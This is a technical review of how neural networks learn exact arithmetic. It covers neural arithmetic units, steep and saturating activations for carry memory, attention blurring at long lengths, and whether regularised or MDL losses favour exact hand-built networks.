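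1 − W ≈ 1 / (2√t).

With the formula, a million steps of size 0.01 leave an error of 0.005. The plain weight needed only 1,000 such steps to reach an error millions of times smaller. The formula would need about 8 × 10³³ steps to reach the rounding point. Adam, the optimiser in most experiments with these units, enlarges the steps when gradients are small, so the delay is less extreme in practice, but the flat ends of the formula still don't speed up the last part of the approach.

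### Gates that choose at random, and clipped weights

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, traced the NALU's failures to several causes. One is the usual random initialization, which makes Ŵ equally likely to be positive or negative. The gradient for M̂ contains the factor tanh(Ŵ), so the gradient averages zero over starting points.

Division causes more trouble because the output can become very large when an input is close to zero. A weight of −1 on an input of 0.001 produces 1,000, and even slightly negative weights can have this effect if the input is small enough. Since one formula covers both multiplication and division, a network that only needs to multiply may still have this problem during training.

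The gate can also fail, because once it settles on the wrong path, the right one receives almost no gradient and cannot recover. Madsen and Johansen trained gated units on addition and on multiplication, with 100 seeds for each, and found that the path the gate selected was mostly random and depended little on the task. If each gate independently settled on the right path half the time, all ten gates in a ten-gate network would do so in about one run in a thousand.

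Their neural addition unit, or NAU, drops both tanh and the sigmoid. It trains each weight directly and clips it to the range from −1 to 1 after every step. It also adds a penalty proportional to

min(|W|, 1 − |W|),

which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and largest at ±0.5. Unlike weight decay, this penalty leaves a weight of 1 where it is. A clipped weight can also reach 1 exactly, because near 1 the penalty pushes it upwards at a constant rate until the clipping stops it. The penalty has to start late, though. If it acted from the beginning, it would push a weight that happened to be at 0.4 down to 0, even if its correct value was 1.

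For multiplication, Madsen and Johansen designed the neural multiplication unit, or NMU, which multiplies together the terms

W_i x_i + 1 − W_i

for all inputs, with weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 turns the term into x_i, and a weight of 0 turns it into 1, which leaves the product unchanged. For the inputs 6 and 7, the weights [1, 1] give 42 and [1, 0] give 6. The NMU needs no logarithms, so it handles zero and negative numbers, but it cannot divide.

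In the main test, a network received 100 numbers. It had to learn which of them belonged to each of two overlapping sums, and add, subtract, multiply or divide the two sums. The training numbers lay between 1 and 2 and the test numbers between 2 and 6. A run succeeded if its test error was below that of an almost perfect network whose weights were off by 10⁻⁵. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded over 100 seeds.

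| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear layers | 100% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| NALU | 14% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| NALU paths without a gate | 100% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| NAU, with an NMU for multiplication | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |

Success by this standard is not exactness. Weights wrong by 10⁻⁵ would make a million plus a million come out 20 too low.

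The ungated NAC solved addition every time, but its weights did not settle on −1, 0 and 1. Averaged over successful runs, its worst weight was 0.23 from the nearest of these values, only slightly better than the 0.25 for plain linear layers. For the NAU, the average was 0.00003. The NAC's answers could still be right because two hidden neurons can each carry part of an input, say with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and the next layer can add the parts together. Madsen and Johansen conclude that the tanh and sigmoid formula does not produce the discrete weights it was designed to produce.

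Madsen and Johansen also tested a version of the logarithmic unit that computes its weights with a sigmoid alone, which keeps them between 0 and 1 and makes division impossible. It learned multiplication in all 100 runs, up from 31. A version with clipped weights and the new penalty succeeded in 93. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing division, so the sigmoid does not explain all of the earlier failures. The NMU did better than both versions when the network had many more hidden neurons than it needed.

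Training such a unit together with a network that supplies its inputs can again lead to unintended weights. Madsen and Johansen connected the NMU to an image network and trained the pair to multiply handwritten digits. In some solutions, the image network output 81 for a 9 and the NMU used a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. They needed an additional penalty on the image network's output to prevent this.

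### A penalty that forces the parameters outwards

In *iNALU*, Schlör, Ring and Hotho (2020) kept tanh and the sigmoid but fixed other parts of the unit. Their improved NALU gives each path its own weights, restores the sign of a product, makes the gate independent of the inputs and limits very large intermediate values. Training restarts from new random weights if it stalls. A penalty pushes Ŵ, M̂ and the gate parameter away from zero until each has an absolute value of at least 20. This penalty applies only after ten passes through the data, and only if the training loss is below 1.

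In one example, a network trained on an addition task for ten passes without this penalty had a loss of 5.95 × 10⁻⁴ on the training range and 4.46 × 10¹¹ on numbers outside it. Five more passes with the penalty reduced these losses to 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ and 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹. Five more passes without it reduced the loss on the training range to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ but increased the loss outside it to 8.76 × 10¹⁴. The two continuations differed only in the penalty, so they are fairly convincing evidence of its effect, at least for a network that had already found a good fit.

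The limit of 20 lies between the two rounding points calculated above. At 20, tanh rounds to 1 in the 64-bit format, but the sigmoid is still 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ below 1. (Schlör and colleagues give the gap as less than 10⁻⁹.) A million plus a million would then be wrong by about 0.004, which disappears if the answer is rounded to a whole number. In the 32-bit format, the weight would be exactly 1.

Whether the penalty can help depends on where training starts. Schlör and colleagues tried 27 combinations of average starting values for Ŵ, M̂ and the gate parameter, on inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The success rate for addition ranged from 0% to 100%. With the best combination, training succeeded every time on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but it never succeeded on division with any combination.

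### Narrow training ranges

These papers used different tasks, ranges and definitions of success, so Mistry and colleagues retested the units on the simplest possible task, in which a network with two inputs and one output learns a single operation. They trained each network on one of nine ranges, such as 1 to 2, 10 to 20 or −2 to 2, and tested it on numbers outside that range, with 25 seeds per range.

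The NAU learned addition and subtraction in every run. The NMU learned multiplication in every run on seven ranges, but in only 68% of runs on −1.2 to −1.1 and 80% on −2 to −1. The NALU failed in some runs for every operation on every range. For example, when trained on numbers between 1 and 2, it learned addition in 80% of runs, subtraction in 12%, multiplication in 8% and division in none. No unit learned division on all ranges, although the task was only to divide one number by another.

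Subtraction was especially hard on the ranges 1.1 to 1.2 and −1.2 to −1.1. The improved NALU succeeded in 56% and 40% of runs on these ranges, respectively, and in every run on the other seven. The NAU always succeeded but took more than twice as long on these two ranges as on the others. Neither unit had this difficulty with addition.

When both inputs lie between 1.1 and 1.2, they are almost equal, so the loss depends mainly on the sum of the two weights. For addition, this sum must be 2. An ordinary layer could use the weights [1.3, 0.7], which are wrong by at most 0.03 within the training range but by 1.44 for the inputs 6 and 1.2. If no weight can exceed 1, only [1, 1] sums to 2. For subtraction, the weights must sum to 0. The limit allows [0.7, −0.7], which is also wrong by at most 0.03 within the training range, so training has to find [1, −1] from very small errors.

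Addition also loses this advantage when the network receives extra inputs. With eight irrelevant numbers from the same narrow range, ten weights of 0.2 also sum to 2, so they give almost the right answer. Mistry and colleagues found that the NAU failed to learn addition reliably on exactly these two ranges when it had eight irrelevant inputs. Subtraction failed on the same two ranges with 98 irrelevant inputs.

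### The Domain Mixed Unit

*The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, September 2025) reported a unit that solved the whole benchmark, including division. The unit succeeded in all 900 runs, one for each combination of four operations, nine ranges and 25 seeds. The table compares it with earlier units by the number of ranges, out of nine, on which every run succeeded. The RealNPU was designed for powers and division.

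| Unit | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improved NALU | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| NAU or NMU | 9 | 9 | 7 | – |
| RealNPU | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Domain Mixed Unit | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Like the NALU, the Domain Mixed Unit applies one set of weights to the inputs and to their logarithms, and a gate mixes the two results. The unit computes signs separately. But in the benchmark, Curry fixed the weights before training, at [1, 1] for addition and multiplication and [1, −1] for subtraction and division. Training set only the two numbers in the gate, which determine whether the unit adds or multiplies in one version and whether it subtracts or divides in the other.

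The comparison in the table is not fair, because the other units had to learn the weight of −1 that turns multiplication into division, which is where they usually failed, whereas Curry openly set it by hand. When the weights are trained too, the unit converges far less often, and for subtraction the slope of the loss can push the second weight in the wrong direction. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that gradient descent can set this gate, but no evidence that it can find the weights.

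### Whether steep functions make training reliable

tatjam guessed that weights train reliably if the functions are stiff enough. The NALU's record is against this as a general rule, because it has the saturating formula and fails often. The NAU has no saturating function at all and was the most reliable unit for addition and subtraction. Bounded weights do seem to help, since plain linear layers learned subtraction in only 7% of runs in Madsen and Johansen's test and the NAC learned it in all of them. But clipping provides the same bound without a curve.

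A variant called the Golden Ratio NALU, or G-NALU, provides some evidence on the effect of steepness. Its inventors wanted smoother gradients, so they replaced the number e in tanh and the sigmoid with the golden ratio, 1.618. This is the same as multiplying every parameter by ln 1.618, or 0.48, before applying the usual functions, so the curves are about half as steep. In the benchmark by Mistry and colleagues, the G-NALU did worse than the NALU at addition on eight of the nine ranges, and both scored zero on the ninth.

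The effect of steepness is hard to separate from that of training speed, so this apparent support for stiffness is uncertain. Training σ(kM̂) by gradient descent with step size η is the same as training an ordinary sigmoid with step size k²η, from a starting point k times as large. A steeper curve therefore changes where the weight starts and how fast it moves, but not which values it can reach. Since all runs stopped after 50,000 steps, the G-NALU may simply have trained too slowly.

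Curry's gate best supports tatjam's guess. For multiplication on the range −0.2 to −0.1, it settled on a mixture of 20% addition and 80% multiplication that gave nearly correct answers. Making the gate steeper fixed this. Curry expects smaller ranges to need an even steeper gate, and training to become unstable at some point. This is close to trueismywork's objection that stiff functions do not scale.

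The designers of the successful units all left little for training to determine. A NAU with two inputs has nine settings if each weight is −1, 0 or 1. For the inputs 2 and 3, these give nine different outputs, and only [1, 1] gives 5. A program could try all nine on this one example and find the correct weights without gradient descent. Curry's unit has only two intended settings once the weights are fixed. The limited choice of settings also explains the high precision, because a weight close to 1 can only be intended as 1, and rounding it makes the addition as exact as the number format allows.

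With 100 inputs, a single row of weights has 3¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and the design does not specify which inputs matter. If the answer is a plain sum, ordinary linear algebra can still find every weight from 100 independent examples. The problem is no longer linear if the answer is the product of two unknown sums, as in Madsen and Johansen's multiplication task. Training found suitable weights for that task in 98 of 100 runs, with a unit that Madsen and Johansen had built to multiply but not divide.

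## Steep and saturating activation functions

In the experiments by Trask and colleagues, networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons consistently failed on numbers outside the training range. A tanh neuron never outputs more than 1, so a weighted sum of a fixed number of them cannot produce arbitrarily large values. Saturation is useful in digit arithmetic, where a carry is only ever 0 or 1. On the flat part of the curve, a slightly wrong input gives almost the same output as a correct one, which helps a network remember a bit over many steps.

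### Error and gradient

The carry neuron of the ripple adder computes step(a + b + c − 1.5), with a margin of at least 0.5 on either side of the threshold. To make the neuron trainable, a designer can replace the step with a sigmoid σ(kz), where z is the distance from the threshold and k is the gain, which sets the steepness. At z = 0.5, the output falls short of 1 by

σ(−k/2),

and the slope of the curve is

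k · σ(k/2) · σ(−k/2).

| Gain k | Error at z = 0.5 | Slope at z = 0.5 | Slope at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.066 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 |
| 40 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 |

An error in the incoming carry is multiplied by this slope in the outgoing carry. At a gain of 10, an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0007, and after a few positions it is negligible. But gradient descent multiplies by the same slope when it computes how an earlier carry affected a later mistake, so over ten positions the training signal shrinks to a few trillionths of its size. If the carries sit near the threshold, the signal grows by a factor of 2.5 per position, or almost 10,000 over ten. The small slope that corrects errors therefore also makes gradients vanish, which supports trueismywork's objection to stiff functions.

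A steep neuron on the wrong side of its threshold is also hard to correct by training, because its slope there is small. For a neuron that produces the final answer, the common cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) solves this, since its gradient cancels the small slope. The carry neuron is hidden, so this cancellation doesn't apply to it.

### A carry that drifts and a carry that is restored

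The saturated-linear function, as Siegelmann (1991) defines it, outputs 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. An adder can use it to compute

carry out = sat(a + b + c − 1).

This formula is correct for all eight combinations of bits. If both digits are 0, the carry becomes 0, and if both are 1, it becomes 1, so any earlier error disappears in these positions. But if exactly one digit is 1, the formula reduces to sat(c), which copies the old carry along with its error.

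If training leaves the weight on the carry at 0.999, a carry of 1 loses a thousandth of its value at every position of a carry chain, and after 693 positions it is closer to 0 than to 1. In the sigmoid version with a gain of 10 and the same weight, the carry settles at 0.9927, however long the chain is. With a weight of exactly 1, it would settle at 0.9928.

Random tests would almost never reveal the difference, since a chain of 693 given positions occurs in only about one in 10²⁰⁸ random binary sums.

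Doubling the steepness of the saturated-linear adder is enough to repair it:

carry out = sat(2(a + b + c) − 2.5).

In a carry chain, this function turns any stored value of 0.75 or more into exactly 1 and any value of 0.25 or less into exactly 0. It needs no large weights and leaves no error. However, its slope is exactly zero on the flat parts, so gradient descent gets no signal there.

### How much gain is enough

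In a carry chain, the sigmoid adder repeatedly applies c → σ(k(c − 0.5)). Omlin and Giles (1994) analysed this function in *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*. When the gain k is below 4, every starting value drifts to 0.5 and the bit is lost. At a gain of 3, a carry of 1 falls to 0.52 after ten positions. Above 4, there are two stable values, one near 0 and one near 1, so the network can hold a bit indefinitely.

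Omlin and Giles studied the function to build finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that move from one state to another as they read symbols. The binary adder is an automaton with two states, carry 0 and carry 1. Their network has one sigmoid neuron for each state and one more for the answer. Each weight multiplies the product of a state neuron's output and an input symbol, and is H, −H or 0, so H acts as the gain. They prove that for any automaton, a large enough finite H makes the network follow it correctly on strings of any length.

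For one randomly generated automaton with 100 states, the proof guarantees correct behaviour at H = 13.8. This is well above 4 because neurons that should output 0 output slightly more, and in the worst case many of these small outputs add up in one neuron. Much smaller values were enough in tests, where networks for automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states correctly classified all 1,000 strings of length 1,000 once H exceeded 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1, respectively. Automata in which many states lead to the same one needed a larger H, and in the worst case the required H grows without limit as the number of states increases.

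Omlin and Giles say they do not claim that such a solution can be learned, but they cite a personal communication from Tino that weights of about 6 also often appear in trained networks. At a gain of 6, the slope half a unit from the threshold is still 0.27, so reliable memory does not require the extreme steepness that makes training hopeless.

Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, gives a shorter proof for addition, using a hand-built recurrent adder with three tanh neurons. One of them stores the carry by computing

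h → tanh(4(a + b) + 2h − 4.5).

Any value from −1 to −0.7 counts as carry 0, and any value from 0.7 to 1 as carry 1. For each possible pair of digits, the next step maps every value in either interval to a value strictly inside the correct one. For example, when exactly one digit is 1, a stored 0.7 becomes tanh(0.9), or 0.716. Because the carry always stays within these intervals, the adder is exact for numbers of any length, and it remains so if the weights change slightly.

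The recurrent weight of 2 corresponds to a sigmoid gain of 8. Anselmi also describes an adder with a recurrent weight of 1, which corresponds to exactly the critical gain of 4. In a carry chain, its carry neuron applies h → tanh(h) at each position, which preserves the sign of h but shrinks its size to about 0.04 after 1,000 positions. That adder is exact in ideal arithmetic but has no safety margin, so rounding errors can eventually flip the carry.

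### What saturation rules out

A network can also use the sloping middle of a saturating function. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that networks of saturated-linear neurons with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. About 1,000 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Such a network could in principle multiply numbers of any length, which a fixed set of neurons restricted to 0 and 1 cannot do. But it has to store unlimited information in the digits of a few real values, and the sloping middle of the function doesn't protect those values from noise.

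*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) excludes such solutions by multiplying all of a network's weights by a number N and letting N grow without limit. Every tanh then becomes a step between −1 and 1. In this limit, a simple recurrent network with m neurons has at most 2^m states, and Merrill proves that such networks can recognise exactly the patterns that finite automata can. For strings below any fixed length, some finite N is enough to give the right answers. Later work calls networks in this limit saturated, and *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes saturation as a simplifying assumption that excludes representations likely to be impractical or unlearnable.

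Trained networks do not always satisfy the assumption that their units are saturated. Merrill trained recurrent networks with two hidden units on strings that contain a run of one letter followed by an equally long run of another. The task requires counting, which a saturated tanh network cannot do beyond a fixed limit. Yet after training on runs of up to 1,000 letters, the tanh network was 100% accurate on runs of 2,000 to 2,200. When Merrill added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's memory, accuracy fell to 49.9%. An LSTM, whose memory cell has no upper bound and can add 1, was still 99.9% accurate with the noise.

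### Discrete states in trained networks

Noise can also make neurons saturate. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added noise to the inputs of tanh neurons during training. Near zero, where tanh is steep, the noise passes straight through to the output and raises the loss, so training moves the neurons to the flat ends of the curve. A penalty on the weights switches off the neurons that the task doesn't need.

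One of Oliva and Lago-Fernández's tasks was adding base-4 numbers digit by digit. Only six of the 20 neurons remained active after training, and their outputs were always close to −1 or 1. Only one neuron sent its output back into the recurrent layer, so it presumably held the carry. On two pattern-recognition tasks, they tested 20 networks on strings of a million symbols, although no training string was longer than 100. The networks trained with noise stayed at 100% accuracy, while an LSTM eventually began to make mistakes. They do not show this test for addition.

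*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) explains why some newer recurrent networks drift. Many of these, including the well-known Mamba design, compute each state as a weighted sum of the previous one plus a constant. The weights may depend on the current input but not on the state, which allows fast parallel computation. Suppose some input should leave every state unchanged, as a pair of digits summing to 1 leaves the carry. The update must then return the points for carry 0 and carry 1 to themselves. Because the update is linear apart from a constant, it also preserves any error along the line between them. Chung and colleagues prove this for any number of states. The drifting adder above is the simplest case, since its carry update in a chain is c → c.

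Chung and colleagues trained 13 types of recurrent network to keep track of a changing state, such as the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements. Training sequences had up to 60 steps and test sequences up to 1,000. Only the two types whose updates depend on the state, one of them an ordinary tanh network, passed at 1,000 steps on all three tasks, with one layer or two. On the three-object task with one layer, the best of the other 11 reached 500 steps, and Mamba never completed its training. When Chung and colleagues disturbed the memory of the tanh network, the error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps.

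These figures come from the best of 81 runs for each type, task and depth, and passing required only 90% accuracy, so they are evidence of stable memory but not of exactness. Saturation isn't strictly necessary, since a ReLU network, which has no upper bound, also passed the three-object task at length 1,000. The important property is a slope that can differ from state to state, so that errors shrink around each valid state while the states stay apart.

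Anselmi trained a recurrent adder with only two tanh neurons, using a loss that is zero when the network assigns the correct bit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 and that penalises overconfidence above 0.98. In a run on all 256 pairs of 4-bit numbers, the loss fluctuated for thousands of passes through the data, then dropped to zero at pass 8,717. A run on only the 16 sums of two numbers from 0 to 3 also reached zero, but needed 302,834 passes and a modified optimiser. The trained networks made no mistakes on any sum of numbers with up to 14 bits, on long random sequences or on specially chosen hard cases.

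Anselmi then adjusted the weights of some trained networks by hand and proved that one of the resulting adders is exact for numbers of any length. Its carry values lie in two narrow intervals, from −0.058 to 0.015 and from 0.21 to 0.283, which hardly anyone designing an adder from scratch would have chosen. Because the proof still holds after small changes to the weights, Anselmi concludes that suitably optimised training inevitably reaches such solutions. That doesn't follow, because gradient descent could still get stuck elsewhere even though it needn't hit a single point.

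### Hard functions and a saturation cost

In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) replaced every sigmoid and tanh in the Neural GPU with a piecewise linear version. These functions reach their limits exactly and have a constant slope in between, so gradients do not shrink as an output approaches 0 or 1. But the slope is zero past the limits, so a neuron that is in that range for nearly all inputs stops learning.

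They therefore added a saturation cost to the loss, equal to

max(0, |x| − 0.9)

for each use of such a function. (The paper prints min instead of max, but only max has the effect it describes.) Despite its name, this cost discourages saturation. It keeps neurons in or near the sloping part, where they can still learn, and its weight is low enough to make the total about 100 times smaller than the ordinary loss.

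Freivalds and Liepins trained five networks to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits and tested them on 200-bit numbers. The networks got about 99% of the output bits right after roughly 800 training steps, whereas the original Neural GPU needs 30,000 steps to learn the task. With the ordinary smooth functions, the modified networks fitted the training data easily but did badly on 200-bit numbers. Training was unstable when the networks used the hard functions without the saturation cost. The design therefore needed both the hard functions and the saturation cost, though it also included other changes.

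None of the five networks was exact. On the longest test inputs, about 2,000 bits per number, the best network got 19 of 1,024 products wrong. Most made a few mistakes even on short inputs, sometimes on inputs from the training data. Hard activation functions can produce exact bits, but a network can still pass errors along if some rare inputs put its neurons on the sloped part of the function.

The saturation cost and the noise used by Oliva and Lago-Fernández push neurons in opposite directions because they address different problems. A hard function already outputs its exact limits, so the main risk is dead neurons, while a smooth tanh needs inputs far from zero before its output is close to its limits.

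### Attention that blurs as the input grows

Transformers face a related problem when they look up a digit. Each attention head gives every position a score s and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which divides e^s for each position by the sum over all positions. If the right position scores δ higher than all n − 1 others, its weight is

e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1).

With δ = 10, this is 0.9993 for 16 positions but only 0.02 for a million. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that a standard transformer cannot avoid this blurring. Its inputs come from a finite set of tokens, which bounds the scores, and with bounded scores every weight shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer.

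In their experiment, a small network with one attention head learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average gap was 5.7, and a head with that gap can't give one position more than half its weight when there are more than about 300 positions. The widest gap they found, 14.8, would let a head do so with over two million positions.

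A blurred lookup can still give an exact digit if a steep neuron rounds the result. If the head gives the correct bit a weight above 0.5, the other positions together cannot push the result across the midpoint. At δ = 10, this works for up to about 22,000 positions. A decimal digit stored as a single value from 0 to 9 needs a weight above 17/18, which limits the input to about 1,300 positions. A designer can therefore make the lookup exact for any fixed length by choosing large enough scores, but not for all lengths at once.

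Veličković and colleagues tried lowering the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the scores, whenever attention looked too spread out. Without retraining, this raised accuracy on sets of 16,384 items only from 12.4% to 14.0%. Setting the temperature to zero, so that all the weight goes to the highest score, can reduce accuracy because the wrong item often scores highest on large inputs. Others multiply the scores by log n. The right position's advantage is then n^δ instead of e^δ, and its weight approaches 1 as n grows if δ is greater than 1.

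*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with α-entmax, which can give low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. If the number of relevant positions is fixed, α-entmax needs a score gap that does not depend on the input length n, whereas softmax needs one that grows with log n. Softmax can also become too sharp. *SSA* (2025) finds that when one input value is much larger than the rest, softmax gives it nearly all the weight, even if the task requires attention to several values.

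### Sharpening during training

Since gentle curves train well and steep ones compute well, one approach is to start with a gentle curve and steepen it gradually during training. At a gain of 4, the carry neuron's slope is still 0.42 at half a unit from its threshold, which is enough for training to correct mistakes. Once every total falls on the correct side of the threshold, raising the gain only moves the neuron's output closer to 0 or 1. The approach fails if the network comes to rely on values between 0 and 1 while the curve is gentle, because steepening the curve then destroys the solution. Oliva and Lago-Fernández used a version of this approach with noise, and found that increasing the noise steadily from zero sometimes gave better results than using the full amount from the start.

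*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) trains a smooth version of a discrete machine and normally turns it into the discrete one with a calibrated memory read and a final training phase in discrete form. Without these steps, and with a constant step size, conversion sometimes failed, and the smooth machine got at least 99% of symbols right at length 40 in 17 of 97 attempts in which the discrete one did not. When the discrete machine did fit the data, it also worked on longer inputs in 19 of 20 cases.

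A straight-through gradient avoids the transition by using the real step function from the beginning. The network computes with hard zeros and ones, but the weight updates are calculated as if the step were a smooth curve. The network is therefore trained in the form it will run in, but with a wrong gradient. The method also does nothing to create a safety margin. If the carry threshold starts at 0.9, where a total of 1 wrongly produces a carry, updates raise it until it passes 1 and then stop, perhaps at 1.01. That is harmless as long as every input is exactly 0 or 1, but an error of 0.02 in a later, smoother version of the network would flip the carry.

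Rounding between steps is even simpler. Back de Luca and colleagues round the network's predictions at each step so noise cannot build up. Papazov and colleagues switch to a discrete machine only after training, when they extract their tables of rules. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) forces everything a sorting network passes from one step to the next through a discrete bottleneck. After training on lists of 16 items, the network executed the algorithm perfectly on lists of 64 and 128. But it needed carefully chosen training signals for its intermediate steps, including one for the global signal that controls its state changes, so its designers had to know much of the algorithm beforehand.

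## Whether the training loss prefers the exact weights

When training produces a network that is almost exact, the optimiser may have missed weights with a lower loss, or the loss may be lower for the flawed network than for an exact one. A better optimiser would help only in the first case, because in the second it would just reach the wrong weights faster.

A golden network, a hand-built network known to solve its task perfectly, can help separate these explanations. A researcher can compare its loss on the training data with the trained network's loss. A more direct test is to start training from the golden weights and see whether they change. For a neuron that adds two real values, the weights stay at [1, 1] under plain squared error, because the slope of the loss is zero there. Adding weight decay moves them slightly below 1, where the loss is then lowest.

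### A network that counts

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compared losses in this way for the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network reads a string symbol by symbol and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, including an end marker. After an a, the correct probabilities are 0.7 for another a and 0.3 for a b, because the strings are randomly generated with these probabilities. After the first b, the rest of the string is certain, but the network must have counted the a's to predict where the string ends.

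The golden network is an LSTM with three memory cells. An LSTM updates each cell by the rule

c → f · c + i · g,

where f and i are sigmoids and g is a tanh. If f and i are 1, and g is 1 for an a and −1 for a b, the cell holds the number of a's not yet matched by a b. This recipe comes from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. To saturate the functions, Lan and colleagues used weights and biases of 127 and −127, with a few weights of 254 to control which cell the output layer reads. The network is correct for every n in ideal arithmetic. (In the 32-bit format, the counter gets stuck at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, where adding 1 no longer changes it.)

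Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and seeds, and chose the best network by its loss on a separate set of strings. That network had trained on 950 strings with at most 21 a's. It was correct up to n = 72 but failed at n = 73, where its count had decayed and it accepted a string with one b too few.

Earlier work had found similar leaks. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) found saturated gates in only a few trained LSTMs and concluded that longer training was not a practical way to achieve exact counting. A single linear cell counts brackets exactly if its recurrent weight is 1 and its weights for opening and closing brackets cancel, but *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) found that even these cells generally don't meet the exact conditions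 after training.

### Which network has the lower loss

The table shows the lowest training loss that Lan and colleagues found near each network. L1 adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, and L2 adds their squares, as weight decay does. Both penalties are multiplied by 0.1. The last row uses minimum description length, or MDL, which penalizes the number of bits needed to write down the weights.

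| Objective | Golden network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy with L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy with L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The flawed network does much better than the exact one under L1 and L2, partly because the exact network's gate weights were set using 127, and their squares alone add up to about 400,000. Weights of 18 would be enough to saturate the gates in the 32-bit format. They would cut the whole network's sum of squares to roughly 9,000, still far above the trained network's sum of about 420. Lan and colleagues concede that some other perfect network might do better under these penalties, though they think it unlikely.

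Without a penalty, the two networks have almost the same loss. But the best network trained without early stopping or a penalty had a loss of 0.357, slightly lower than the golden network's, yet it got only about 65% of the predictable symbols right on strings with up to 1,500 a's. A wrong network can have a lower loss than a perfect one because the training set is a finite sample. Suppose 33 of 100 a's in the sample happen to be followed by a b. Predicting the true probability of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.6363, while predicting 0.33 gives 0.6342. A network can also lower its loss by learning that no string in the sample has more than 21 a's.

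The leaking counter, however, adds almost nothing to the training loss. Only about one string in 200 billion has 73 or more a's, so even a very large random sample would hardly ever contain one.

Lan and colleagues argue that such failures come from the objectives and that more training or data would not fix them. This is convincing for L1 and L2. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, also derived exact weight conditions for counting with a single ReLU cell, and Lan and colleagues report that these weights are not optima of cross-entropy or squared error. For cross-entropy alone, however, the claim about data is too strong. As the sample grows, its frequencies approach the true probabilities, and no prediction has a lower expected cross-entropy than the true probabilities. The remaining obstacle is that long strings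 are rare.

### Charging for the bits in each weight

MDL treats learning as compression. It looks for the network that minimises

(bits to describe the network) + (bits to describe the training data, given the network).

The second part is the cross-entropy summed over the training data, measured in bits. The first part depends on how the weights are encoded. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign and a whole-number code for each of the numerator and denominator. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits: k ones for the length, a zero as separator, and the digits themselves. The weight 2/5 therefore takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

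| Weight | L2 penalty | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 43 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 127 | 16,129 | 19 |

L2 regularisation penalises a weight of 0.999 slightly less than a weight of 1, whereas minimum description length (MDL) penalises it six times as much. L1 and L2 also hardly penalise a small weight with many decimal places, even though it can store memorised details of the training data.

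However, gradient descent cannot minimise this code length. A weight of 1 takes 7 bits to encode, while weights of 1.001, 1.002 and 1.004 take 43, 39 and 35. The length jumps up and down between neighbouring values, so there is no slope to follow towards the short fractions.

The jaggedness also weakens one of Lan and colleagues' arguments. They varied the golden network's weights along two random directions and found that, under MDL, the golden network had the lowest loss in the area. But a random step turns nearly all of its 108 weights, most of them zeros, into long fractions, so almost any network with simple weights would have a lower loss than the networks around it. The comparison with the trained network is better evidence, although it involves only one language and one golden network.

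*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* used a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent. The algorithm repeatedly picked two networks from a population of 125,000, removed the worse one and replaced it with a mutated copy of the better one. A mutation could add or remove a neuron or a connection, change an activation function, or alter a weight's numerator or denominator. The same search ran on aⁿbⁿ with several objectives. The losses are in bits per symbol, and the best possible test loss is 0.258.

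| Objective | Hidden neurons | Connections | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data alone | 126 | 299 | 0.373 | Infinite |
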